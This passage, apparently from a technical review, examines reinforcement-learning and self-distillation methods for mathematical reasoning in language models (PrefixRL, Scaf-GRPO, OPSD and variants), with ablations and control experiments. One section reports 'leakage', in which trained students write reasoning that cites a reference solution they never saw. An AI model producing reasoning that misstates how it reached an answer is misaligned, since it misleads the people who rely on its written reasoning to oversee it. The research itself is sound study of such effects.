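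The experiments give better reasons for optimism. In a comparison that matched compute and counted the initial search for traces, PrefixRL reached a given training accuracy about twice as fast as fine-tuning on the traces followed by reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was more than 45 points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On contest problems outside the training set, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 29.2 to 49.4 per cent on HMMT 2025.

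PrefixRL also beat LUFFY on these contests. Setlur and colleagues report pass@k leads of more than 10 points over all their baselines, but they don't give LUFFY's scores in the text. Their claim of double the efficiency at equal compute isn't based on a comparison with LUFFY. They also ran LUFFY on the initial model's own traces instead of DeepSeek-R1's. This compares two uses of the same material fairly, but it removes the stronger model's reasoning, which may account for much of LUFFY's original gain.

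### Hints that become more specific

A prefix commits the student to an approach for at least the opening steps, while a hint in the prompt can leave the approach more open. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of hint, which DeepSeek-R1 writes from the reference solution. The first names a useful concept or formula, the second outlines a plan, and the third gives a concrete calculation.

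For the first 15 per cent of training, the student works without hints, because many early failures disappear with practice. After that, if every rollout in a group fails, the program reveals the hints a piece at a time, from the most abstract to the most concrete, and stops at the first correct answer. That answer replaces one of the failed rollouts. Hints for a problem stop once the student solves it at least once in a group without them, rather than on a fixed schedule. Over the whole run of the 7B model, only 17.4 per cent of samples triggered hints.

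With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Scaf-GRPO averaged 50.9 per cent across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.2 for GRPO and 46.6 for LUFFY retrained on the same data. It also led GRPO by 2.7 to 3.9 points on four other models. However, each score comes from one answer per question, using the method's best checkpoint. About three quarters of the 5.7-point lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, where Scaf-GRPO solved ten more of the 100 questions. Scaf-GRPO reached its best checkpoint in about 12 hours and GRPO in 13. Zhang and colleagues don't give a time for LUFFY, so the comparison with LUFFY can't be treated as equal-compute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Scaf-GRPO and LUFFY both scored 37.3.

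The ablations support giving as little help as possible. Skipping to the concrete hint lowered the average to 48.4, and revealing each hint in full lowered it to 47.7. Giving hints from the first step lowered the score by 9.2 per cent, or nearly 5 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to dependence on hints. The smaller differences could be noise, since three AIME questions change the average by 1.4 points.

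*Beacon* (2026) uses a similar rule for a model that uses tools to reason about images. When all eight rollouts fail, Gemini-3.1-Pro solves the problem and writes a hint that leaves out the answer, so the model being trained can't earn the reward by copying the answer from its prompt.

### From the hinted problem to the bare one

A correct rollout with a hint doesn't directly teach the student to solve the problem without it. In Scaf-GRPO, the probability ratio for that rollout is computed with the hint in the prompt both before and after the update, so training makes the solution more likely when the hint is there. The failed rollouts in the group, which the student wrote without the hint, all get negative advantages. Any improvement on the problem without the hint therefore has to come through the parameters the student uses for both prompts.

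HDPO avoids this problem by removing the solution from the prompt before training the student on the successful text. Zhang and colleagues tried a related approach that computed the updated probability from the problem alone and the old probability from the problem with the hint, but it made training unstable.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower limit on how much success carries over. Let p_h be the student's chance of success with the hint and p its chance without it. Then

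p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

where ρ measures reliance on the hint. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the hint makes a rollout, averaged over the correct hinted rollouts. If p_h is 50 per cent and ρ is 3, the student must already succeed at least 2.5 per cent of the time on the bare problem, which is often enough for GRPO to find some successes. But ρ adds up over a whole rollout. A hint that makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1 per cent likelier gives a ρ of about 10, and the guaranteed success rate drops to 0.002 per cent. For long reasoning, the limit can be nearly empty even if the hint is subtle.

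A hint's effect while the student can see it is easier to test than its effect once the hint is removed. In *H²R* (2026), giving eight models the solution to an earlier part of a problem improved accuracy by 0.7 to 17.4 per cent, depending on the model and on which part it solved. That experiment involved no training, so it provides no evidence that the benefit lasts without the hint.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure carry-over during training. They counted how often a problem that had needed hints was later solved without them, and compared this with how often GRPO went from total failure to success. Over 300 steps, the counts were 2,670 and 1,123 for the 1.5B model, but only 483 and 434 for the 7B model. Yet the 7B model gained more on the benchmarks, so these counts don't explain the improvement well. A problem with a small but constant chance of being solved will also be counted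 eventually, even if the model learns nothing.

Setlur and colleagues provide stronger evidence from separate experiments that trained only on prefixed problems and tested with prefixes of every length. PrefixRL's main runs also include bare problems, so their scores don't isolate what the student learned from prefixes. In the separate experiments, accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the bare problem. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy on the bare problem took up to 800 steps to improve. When the long prefixes came from a different model, that improvement was still weak after 800 steps.

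The student learned to do more than reproduce the prefix. On one problem, about 90 per cent of its continuations initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in more than half of the prefixes. During training, the student gradually replaced that theorem with one it had used in fewer than 2 per cent of its first attempts. It made the same change when given the problem without a prefix, although it had never trained on the problem in that form.

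Another experiment used two problems that rely on similar reasoning, one about a sports league and one about friendships among 300 people. Setlur and colleagues rewarded the student only for solving the league problem, but its prompt also contained the friendship problem and a full solution. After training, the student's pass@4 was 63 per cent on the league problem and 60 per cent when given the friendship problem alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem raised its pass@4 there to only 18 per cent. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit.

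The student became barely more likely to write the displayed friendship solution, so it probably did not memorise the solution word for word. It could still have learned the main idea, or just the final answer. The keyword and league experiments involve only a handful of problems, but together with the tests across prefix lengths, they show that training on a problem with help can change how a model approaches it without help.

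## Whether the student learns what the reference says

In Setlur and colleagues' league experiment, an unrelated problem in the prompt gave no benefit. Several groups have since run a similar control on OPSD, but found that the student usually does about as well when its teacher is given the solution to a different problem as when it is given the solution to the same one.

A sceptic could argue that OPSD is ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher and that the solution is incidental. The teacher has two advantages over the student, the solution and thinking mode. The untrained Qwen3-8B averages 63.1 per cent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 with thinking on, and 19.3 per cent with it off. A teacher in thinking mode is therefore far stronger than its student before it reads any solution, even though the two start with the same parameters. Comparing OPSD with GRPO or with the untrained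 model can't show whether the solution matters, because the teacher has both advantages in every OPSD run.

### The right solution, no solution and another problem's solution

Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two advantages by changing only the reference in the teacher's prompt. The teacher saw the problem's own solution, a blank in its place, or the solution to a different problem. If the student learns the reference's content, the first version should score highest. They trained each version for 200 steps with four random seeds. The table gives avg@12 over the three contests at the best checkpoint, for a thinking teacher and a student trained with thinking off, as in the original OPSD.

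| Model | Thinking at test | Before training | Right solution | No solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 34.4 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 62.4 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 63.1 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 67.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 10.1 | 19.5 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 18.0 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 46.1 |
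| Qwen3-8B | Off | 19.3 | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 21.8 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 52.1 |

Zhao and colleagues reported their results with thinking on. The three versions score nearly the same, but the gains are small above 1.7B. At 8B the whole improvement is about 2 points, so it would be hard to detect whether a control had removed half of it. Adhinarta and colleagues found that almost anything they tried produced this improvement, including a teacher with thinking off and a loss applied only to the last tenth of each rollout, which gave scores from 64.7 to 65.4. The result for the last tenth is some evidence against Zhao and colleagues' argument that a solution's important choices come early.

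The tests with thinking off are more informative because the gains are much larger. The right solution and another problem's solution gave scores within 0.3 points of each other at 4B and 8B, and the wrong solution was slightly ahead at the other two sizes. Adhinarta and colleagues also varied the teacher's thinking mode and ran the test on an Olmo model, for a total of eighteen combinations. The right solution scored highest in three, each time by less than a point.

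Removing the solution had less consistent effects. With thinking off, the empty version was 11.5 points ahead of the right solution at 8B but 11.4 points behind at 4B. Having a solution in the prompt evidently helped the smaller students, though it didn't have to be the right one. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason, since even with the space empty it still introduced a reference solution and instructed the teacher to derive the same final answer.

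Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used a cleaner version of this control, in which the teacher without a solution received exactly the same prompt as the student. They trained for 100 steps with three seeds and tested on five recent contests with thinking off. Students trained with this teacher scored higher than those whose teacher saw the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, although the 1.4-point lead could be due to chance. Adhinarta and colleagues found the opposite at 4B, so how a missing solution is presented seems to matter. Neither result supports the idea that the student needs the right solution.

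### Thinking mode without the switch

Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that the student learns to behave as if thinking mode were on. When they turned off the teacher's thinking, the 8B student scored between 19.1 and 20.4 with its own thinking off, close to the 19.3 it started with. Turning the teacher's thinking on added an average of 7.6 points at 1.7B, 22.9 at 4B, 17.3 at 8B and 28.9 at 14B across the three versions of the reference.

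The students' answers contain direct evidence of this. To turn thinking off, Qwen3's prompt includes an empty, closed thinking block, and the model is supposed to answer immediately. Students with a thinking teacher often reasoned at length anyway, then wrote a second closing marker and a tidy solution. In one example, a trained student began "Not sure what to do with this one" and wrote 2,529 tokens. On the same problem, the untrained model wrote 559 tokens with thinking off and 5,067 with it on.

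For the 8B model, the stray closing marker appeared in 31 per cent of answers after training with the right solution, 40 per cent after training with no solution, and 25 per cent after training with another problem's solution. It appeared in no answers from the untrained model or the model trained with GRPO. A teacher with thinking off produced it in at most 6.7 per cent of answers at any model size.

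Answer length changed too. The untrained 8B model averaged 3,580 tokens with thinking off. At their best checkpoints, students with a thinking teacher averaged 9,750 tokens with the right solution, 13,864 with another problem's solution and 15,493 with none. At all four model sizes, the version with the longest answers scored highest and the one with the shortest scored lowest. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, since at 4B the answers differed in length by only about 6 per cent but the scores differed by almost 12 points. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the versions differed mainly in how much of the thinking behaviour they passed on.

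Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions did even better with thinking off. It reached 50.0 at 8B, against 33.1 for OPSD with the right solution, and beat every version of OPSD at 1.7B and 4B. But with thinking on, the fine-tuned models at 4B and above scored no higher than before training. If they had learned new mathematics from the solutions, they should have improved in both modes.

This kind of gain has limited practical value for a model whose thinking can be turned on. The best 8B student from OPSD scored 44.6 with thinking off and wrote 15,493 tokens per answer, while the untrained model scored 63.1 with thinking on and wrote 18,264.

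Olmo-3-7B-Instruct has no such switch, which makes it a useful check. Adhinarta and colleagues trained it once with itself as the teacher and once with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a separate reasoning model from the same family. Averaged over the three versions of the reference, the model gained 3.6 points with itself as the teacher and 13.8 with Olmo-3-7B-Think. With itself as the teacher, it rose from 37.0 to 40.3 when the solution was left out of the teacher's prompt, and to 41.2 when the correct solution was included. Most of that small gain must come from something other than the solution, perhaps the prompt's instructions to explore different approaches and reconsider.

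Two other groups reached similar conclusions. According to Qiu and Agarwal, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) found in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* that students improve without the correct reference, and that using another problem's solution can give better results than using the correct one on several benchmarks. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the gain to the teacher's thinking mode when the student answers directly. Qiu and Agarwal describe Zhang and Chow's group as taking a milder position, that the reference explains part of the improvement in some settings.

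### A worked example from another problem

Thinking mode can't explain every gain that remains when the teacher is given the wrong solution. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with thinking off for both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a different problem and its solution, and told it that this example was neither a solution nor a hint. Adhinarta and colleagues, by contrast, presented the wrong solution in their prompt as if it were the right one.

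The 8B model averaged 20.4 on the same three contests before training, 31.1 after OPSD with each problem's own solution, and 41.4 after training with other problems' solutions. Ichihara and colleagues argue that any worked solution changes how the teacher writes, including its notation, structure and when it stops, and that the student learns these habits. They trained the 4B model with many additions to the teacher's prompt to find out which kinds of text have this effect. The table gives averages over the three contests.

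| Added to the 4B teacher's prompt | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Right solution (OPSD) | 23.1 |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One algebra solution, the same throughout training | 28.5 |
| The same algebra solution with an error that changes the answer | 29.6 |
| The same algebra solution expanded from 204 to 742 tokens | 26.0 |
| Physics problems and solutions | 15.9 |
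| Right final answer, without a solution | 15.3 |
| Solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

The untrained model scored 18.7. Students scored more than 5 points higher when the teacher saw a single algebra solution than when it saw the right solution to each problem, even when the algebra solution contained an error. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the student learns how to solve each training problem from its reference. Matching the teacher's examples to the branch of mathematics being tested made no clear difference. On 30 algebra problems, students scored 57.4 when the teacher saw algebra examples and 59.1 when it saw geometry examples, and leaving out one borderline problem reversed the order.

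The bottom of the table is harder to interpret. Ichihara and colleagues infer that a substantial mathematical solution is needed, because only contexts containing one improved on the untrained model. But a teacher with the same parameters, thinking mode and prompt as the student would give the same probabilities, so the KL divergence would be zero and training would change nothing, as Qiu and Agarwal point out about their own experiments. A fall from 18.7 to 0.8 therefore suggests that the two prompts differed in some way besides the missing solution, or that the program handled them differently. After training with the 1 + 1 example, answers averaged 19,029 tokens, compared with 6,979 for the varied mathematics examples, and the physics examples led to many repetitive answers that never ended. The low scores may therefore reflect prompts that disrupt the student's ability to finish an answer,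 rather than how much mathematics those prompts contain.

Results for the thinking-off teacher also conflict directly. Ichihara and colleagues' 8B model gained 10.7 points from OPSD with the right solution, while Adhinarta and colleagues' gained 0.2 with the same modes. Qiu and Agarwal also found no lasting gain when the teacher, the student and the test all used the same mode. Ichihara and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their ranking of contexts is uncertain, but gains of 10 and 20 points are too large to explain by sampling noise. The three groups agree that the right solution isn't necessary, but they have not settled whether a thinking teacher is necessary.

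### A teacher that can use the solution but not pass it on

Qiu and Agarwal show that the teacher does use the solution, so the sceptical results can't be explained by the teacher ignoring it. For each model, they chose competition problems that it had failed in all 12 attempts, then had it try again with different material in the prompt.

| Model | Problem alone | With another problem's solution | With the right solution |
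|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9 | 1.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 58.6 |

The content of the solution clearly matters when the teacher writes the answer, though some of the benefit comes from copying. In a blind check, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the solution in the prompt, and fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation. When the teacher had to continue from just after a student's error, the right solution raised its success rate by 22.5 to 26 points, while another problem's solution lowered it.

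In OPSD, however, the teacher only scores text that the student has written, and here the solution was much less useful. When asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the teacher with the solution recognised only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the erroneous ones. Its token probabilities were not much better. Qiu and Agarwal tested whether the teacher and student diverged more on wrong rollouts than on correct ones, and in most settings the divergence separated the two about as well as chance. They also had the student write four short continuations from a point just before an error and used the teacher's probabilities to pick one. Compared with using the student's own probabilities, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points at 1.7B but made no clear difference at 4B or 8B.

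A teacher can therefore know how to finish a problem and still not give useful corrections to the student's attempt. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' premise that a model that understands a solution can use it to grade its own work. It is less of a problem for HDPO, because the informed copy writes the answers itself. The copying that Qiu and Agarwal found is still a reason to check how those answers reach their results.

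Qiu and Agarwal compared students whose teacher saw the solution with students whose teacher saw only the problem. In 100-step runs tested with thinking off, the students taught with the solution scored 1.0 to 1.9 points higher at step 20 but were behind by step 100, so the solution may help a little at the start. In a separate experiment, they trained students for about sixteen passes over small sets of difficult questions. On contests outside the training set, with thinking off, problem-only teachers raised the 4B and 8B students' scores by 16.0 to 22.7 points, while teachers with the solution raised them by 5.7 to 10.7.

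The same experiment included questions that a student had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off. After training, the students still solved these only 3.2 to 7.2 per cent of the time with thinking off, but 61.7 to 78.2 per cent of the time with thinking on. They evidently had the ability to solve many of these questions but could not use it with thinking off. Qiu and Agarwal call the main effect of OPSD "reasoning arbitrage", meaning that the model transfers performance from its stronger mode to its weaker one.

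Qiu and Agarwal also provide the best evidence against the strongest version of the sceptical view. They tested Purified OPSD, Shen and colleagues' variant, which reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the untrained model's predictions. Both teacher and student had thinking on, so the solution was the teacher's only advantage. After 100 steps, the students scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, whereas students trained with standard OPSD scored below them. The gain might still be a context effect of the kind Ichihara and colleagues describe, because a teacher reading another problem's solution would also differ from the student. Running Purified OPSD with mismatched solutions would test this explanation.

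### Shorter hints, categories and critiques

A complete solution may also be a poor thing to show a teacher, because it follows one route and the student may have taken another. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions with three kinds of hint that a large Qwen model wrote in advance from the solutions. The most specific kind names a method or theorem without working through any steps. The next describes how to look at the problem without choosing a method, and the vaguest gives only the area of mathematics and the type of object involved. A fifth version of the prompt contained only the final answer. The table shows avg@12 over the same three contests, using the best checkpoint for each contest.

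| Teacher's extra material | Average tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing without a method | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | – | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

At 4B and 8B, every hint did at least slightly better than the full solution, but the largest leads, 1.4 and 1.6 points, are about the size of the noise in a single run. Tian and colleagues then compared the full solution with the framing and category hints over three seeds. Both hints still led on average at 4B and 8B, including under two scoring methods that didn't select the best checkpoint. Which hint was best varied with the model and the test. The full solution shifted the teacher's initial predictions the most at every size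 but gave the best average only at 1.7B, so a larger shift doesn't mean more useful guidance.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the teacher should see only as much detail as the student can act on. Their results also fit the sceptical account. Giving the teacher a category, such as an area of mathematics, worked nearly as well as giving it the full solution at 1.7B, and better at the larger sizes. Yet a category contains almost nothing the student couldn't work out from the problem. In all five versions, the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, so that difference could explain most of the gain over the untrained model. None of the five gave the teacher only the problem, which would have shown how much of the gain remains without a hint.

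Other researchers have found that material other than full solutions can work better. Kara and Ersoy report that training with a critique aligned with the student's error did 5.27 points better than OPSD with the solution. That is plausible because a critique would identify the error, and Qiu and Agarwal found that a teacher with the solution rarely notices where an attempt went wrong. Tian and colleagues also cite Armandpour and colleagues, who estimated the value of different contexts from the updates they would produce, without training on them. They found that no context was always best, though summaries ranked above complete demonstrations for their larger student.

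These results limit the sceptics' conclusion more than they refute it. They show that what the teacher reads can affect the student, but Ichihara and colleagues had already shown this with material that contained nothing about the problem. Cai and colleagues' Sudoku experiment shows the same thing with a rephrasing instruction. Showing that the student learns from the information itself would require a hint or critique to work better than an equally detailed one written for another problem. The critique is the most promising one to test because it concerns the attempt that the teacher is scoring.

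There is strong evidence that the student doesn't learn from the reference in one common setup, where a Qwen3 teacher reads a complete solution and the student trains on contest mathematics. This evidence may not apply to methods that use other material, such as the error messages in SDPO's coding experiments. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO's coding gains don't carry over to new problems. That doesn't show that the student fails to learn from the feedback, because it can learn what the feedback says about one program and still be unable to use it on the next.

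## Whether the student comes to rely on a reference it cannot see

A student can learn to write as if it had a reference without learning what the reference contains. Yang and colleagues give an example from a model trained with OPSD. The problem asked whether a sample mean was within one dollar of a population mean, and the prompt contained no solution. Partway through, the model assumed there were nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". Later it rechecked its calculation because, it wrote, the reference solution says "No".

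This is the most visible form of leakage. The teacher can sensibly write remarks like these because it has a solution in its prompt. The student learned to write them without having the solution they refer to. Its written reasoning therefore misstates where the number nine came from, and casts doubt on its own result because of an imaginary solution.

### A hundred steps of OPSD

Yang and colleagues counted such leaks over 100 steps of training and found that the number rose throughout. Accuracy on the validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. They also tracked the KL divergence between teacher and student. It fell steadily when the teacher was a stronger model without a reference, but under OPSD it dropped for a few steps and then levelled off near its starting value.

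They repeated the run with two restricted targets. One kept only the teacher's most likely token at each position, and the other only the student's, weighted by the teacher's probability for it. Leakage increased with both. It was worst with the teacher's top token and mildest with the student's, with full OPSD in between.

The counts show that the example is part of a trend of leakage. But they don't measure how often an imaginary reference changes the final answer, and they would leave out any case where the student had absorbed an answer without mentioning a source. They therefore can't show how reliably the written reasoning still describes how the model reached its answer. Leakage and accuracy also rose together for the first 10 to 20 steps, so something other than leakage could have caused the later decline in accuracy.

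### The part of the loss that no student can remove

Yang and colleagues explain the decline by splitting the OPSD loss in two, which leads to the same limit on the student that Hossain and colleagues state. Write r for the reference, P_T(·|r) for the teacher's probabilities when it sees r, and P̄_T for the average of those probabilities over all the references that might accompany the problem. The logarithm inside the forward KL splits into two pieces:

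log(P_T / P_S) = log(P_T / P̄_T) + log(P̄_T / P_S)

The second piece doesn't contain r, so averaging over references turns its weight from P_T into P̄_T, which makes it a KL divergence of its own. The first piece averages to the mutual information between the next token Y and the reference R, given the problem X and the text so far:

average over r of KL(P_T(·|r) ‖ P_S) = KL(P̄_T ‖ P_S) + I(Y; R | X)

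Training the student can reduce only the first term on the right.

In the earlier example of factoring and expanding, the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to the opening its reference uses. Suppose the student starts with a probability of 0.8 for factoring. Its loss is 0.04 when the reference factors and 1.15 when it expands, which averages to 0.59. Training can reduce this average by 0.22, to the 0.37 calculated earlier, by moving the student to an even split.

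This would explain why the divergence stopped falling under OPSD but not under a stronger teacher, whose predictions don't depend on anything hidden from the student. But Yang and colleagues didn't estimate the mutual information separately, so they can't confirm that the divergence levelled off at that value. The remaining loss equals the mutual information only under the forward KL, though other divergences would also leave some loss whenever the teacher's predictions depend on the reference.

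### Where the harm would have to come from

A loss that can't reach zero isn't harmful in itself. For a fixed teacher, the mutual information doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so it adds nothing to the average gradient. On average, OPSD pushes the student in exactly the same direction as a loss that compares it with the average teacher. Yang and colleagues recognise this, and they locate the harm in the gradients from individual references:

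gradient for reference r = shared part + deviation specific to r

The shared part moves the student towards the average teacher, and the deviations average to zero over the references. When the student factors with probability 0.8, a factoring reference raises the logit of factoring by 0.1 and an expanding reference lowers it by 0.7. The shared part is the average of these, −0.3, and the deviations are +0.4 and −0.4. Once the student's probability reaches 0.5, the shared part is zero, but the deviations are unchanged.

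In Yang and colleagues' account, training has two phases. At first the shared part dominates and accuracy rises. Later the deviations dominate, and their accumulated effect leads the student to encode links between particular problems and their references. They believe this causes leakage.

They prove the split and the zero average. They also claim that the deviations grow with the mutual information, but their proof shows only that the deviations vanish when the mutual information is zero. They argue that the deviations can accumulate over a training run, because each update depends on the ones before it and so deviations that average to zero needn't cancel, but they didn't measure this. The same is true of any training on random samples, including GRPO and distillation from a stronger model. Averaging over a batch also shrinks the deviations. With 32 independent problems like the one above,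 the typical deviation falls from 0.4 to about 0.07.

They expect the deviations to build up in a harmful direction because parameters linking problems to references lower the later loss, so training tends to keep them. If something in a problem predicts its reference, learning the link should lower the loss on new problems too. Otherwise, the student has to memorise the reference, which lowers the loss only when the same problem comes up again. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, each step used 256 problems from a set of about 123,000, so 100 steps would cover about a fifth of the set. If the leakage run used similar settings, memorised references can hardly explain a decline that began by step 20.

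The argument is easy to test. If the deviations cause leakage, larger batches should slow it, and so should averaging the teacher's predictions over several references for the same problem. Yang and colleagues varied the distillation target, but they did not vary the batch size or average over references.

They also consider a teacher that shares the student's latest parameters. Anything that helps the student guess the reference could also help the teacher exploit it, which would enlarge the deviations and restart the cycle. Freezing the teacher breaks the cycle, but then the student has nothing more to learn once it matches the average teacher. They conclude that self-distillation can't combine a stable target, continued improvement and freedom from leakage. The last part of this "impossibility trilemma" treats any nonzero deviation as leakage, so it relies on the same unmeasured accumulation.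 Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO diverged when the teacher was always the current student, but training can diverge in this way without leakage.

### Learning the habit without the answer

The theorem also doesn't explain the visible leaks very well. Suppose that, at some point in a rollout, the teacher gives the word "reference" a probability of 0.6 whichever solution is in its prompt. The word then carries no information about which solution that is, so it adds nothing to the mutual information. The average teacher also gives it 0.6, and so does the best possible student. A student that mentions a nonexistent reference has therefore learned to do so from the removable part of the loss, through the shared gradient that Yang and colleagues describe as benign.

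This simpler explanation also fits the results with restricted targets. Full OPSD trains the student towards a probability of 0.6 for "reference". Keeping only the teacher's top token trains the student towards a probability of 1, while keeping only the student's top token can't directly promote the word until it is already the student's first choice. The experiment found the same order of severity, with the teacher's top token worst and the student's top token mildest. Yang and colleagues explain the order by the number of tokens through which the reference enters the gradient, but full OPSD has the most and wasn't the worst, so they have to add that a single token chosen by the teacher concentrates the effect.

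A student can learn to mention a reference solution while learning little of what it contains. This helps to reconcile leakage with the finding that a student usually learns about as well when the teacher is given another problem's solution instead of the right one, since either solution gives the teacher a document to mention.

There is some evidence that a self-distilled student retains traces of individual training problems. *Leaky Students* (2026) uses "leakage" in a different sense, to mean what an outsider can infer about the training data. It tests an attack on Qwen3-1.7B that is meant to rank problems from the training set above problems outside it. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. When the student was taught by a frozen copy of itself with the reference answer, the attack got 59.4 per cent right at the first checkpoint and 69.9 per cent at the last. With a separate external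 teacher, the figures were 72.6 and 87.7 per cent, so retaining such traces is evidently not peculiar to self-distillation. The attack also detects only whether a problem was in the training set, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the student has learned the answer.

### How much the reference changes the teacher

If the reference hardly changed the teacher's predictions, the student would have little to leak. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this change on science questions with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 0.69. At the end of training, the average divergence per token was between 0.026 and 0.046, depending on the subject. Most tokens were near zero, and only 2 to 5 per cent exceeded 0.25.

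Robert and Qader write that seeing the reference changes the model's behaviour at every token, including those that were already correct. This can be true even if predictions differ substantially at only 2 to 5 per cent of tokens, provided most of the changes are tiny. In a rollout of 2,000 tokens, that is still 40 to 100 substantial differences, and a few of those are enough to make the student mention a reference it cannot see. The averages may also understate the effect of an outside solution, because the reference in these experiments was one of the student's own correct rollouts and the model had already been trained for three passes over the data to match its teacher.

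### Weakening the teacher where it disagrees

RLSD avoids a teacher's target altogether by letting the reward set the direction of each update. Li, Shi and colleagues keep the target but move it closer to the student wherever the two disagree. Their method, DemoPSD, starts from SDPO and trains the student to match

target ∝ P_T^(1−α) × P_S^α

At α = 0 this is the teacher, and a larger α gives the student's own prediction more influence. The value of α depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence d at each token:

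α = 0.15 × (2σ(βd) − 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as its input grows, so α rises from 0 towards a maximum of 0.15. The constant β determines how quickly α rises.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1. The divergence is 0.37, which brings α to its maximum when β is 50. The target for that token is then 0.82 instead of 0.9, so even the strongest correction is mild, and on average α was only 0.033 to 0.055. The student's part of the target is also a running average of the student, so it changes as the student trains. With a single reference, DemoPSD therefore slows the student's movement toward the teacher, but the student would still stop moving only when it matched the teacher.

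The results are better than one might expect from such a small correction. The table shows averages over 16 attempts per question. The first two columns are averages over four subjects from SciKnowEval, the benchmark used for training. The last column is the average over three subjects from GPQA Extended, a harder set of graduate-level questions.

| Method | SciKnowEval, mean accuracy | SciKnowEval, best of 16 | GPQA Extended, mean accuracy |
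|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5 | 75.4 | – |
| SDPO | 63.4 | 79.3 | 46.5 |
| DemoPSD | 65.1 | 82.1 | 54.4 |

Much of the difference on GPQA comes from chemistry, where SDPO fell from 40.5 to 28.6 during training and DemoPSD finished at 41.8. DemoPSD's predictions also stayed more varied than SDPO's, which fits its larger lead when only one of 16 attempts has to be correct. But Li, Shi and colleagues tuned β separately for each subject. In biology, DemoPSD scored 39.3 with β at 70, but with β at 100 it scored 36.9, the same score as SDPO. The GPQA figures are averages of three late evaluations, which reduces the noise between checkpoints but not between training runs. Without a GRPO score on GPQA, we can't tell whether the filtered teacher does better there than the reward alone.

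Li, Shi and colleagues treat accuracy on GPQA as a proxy for reduced leakage. Heakl and colleagues take the low scores of OPSD and SDPO in their experiments as confirmation that the two methods leak. Neither inference is safe, because a model can generalise badly for many reasons. DemoPSD's theorem on leakage doesn't settle the matter either. It defines the leakage rate as the average squared difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, then proves that multiplying the differences by 1 − α reduces the rate, which follows from the definition. At the maximum α, the reduction is 28 per cent.

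A large disagreement could also mark the place where the reference is most useful. SC-GRPO gives more weight to those tokens and it too improved on its baselines, though it uses the reward to determine the direction of each update. The size of the disagreement can't distinguish a useful step from a shortcut. Qiu and Agarwal describe another filter, AD-OPSD, that pulls the student partly towards the original model on high-risk tokens. Because the original model is frozen, this filter changes what the student converges to as well as how fast it gets there.

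### Keeping only the changes that recur

*PRESO* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) filters the teacher by checking whether a change that the reference causes on one problem also appears on related problems. A recurring change may reflect a strategy the student could use by itself, while a change unique to one problem is more likely to depend on that problem's answer. The method, PreSO, looks for these changes in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each position before converting them into token probabilities.

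PreSO first replaces full solutions with short hints that GPT-5.5 wrote in advance. Each hint gives a key step without revealing the answer. Training then works as follows:

1. Sort the problems into four clusters by their content.
2. During a warm-up period, train the student to match the informed teacher's hidden states. At each position, record the shift between the hidden state with the hint and the hidden state from the same prompt with the hint left blank.
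3. For each cluster, find the 128 directions that account for most of the recorded shifts.
4. From then on, keep only the part of each shift that lies along those directions, add it to the student's own hidden state, and train the student to match the result.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the hints for two problems shift it by (3, 2) and (3, −2). The first number changes by 3 both times and accounts for most of the total change. If PreSO keeps one direction, both shifts become (3, 0).

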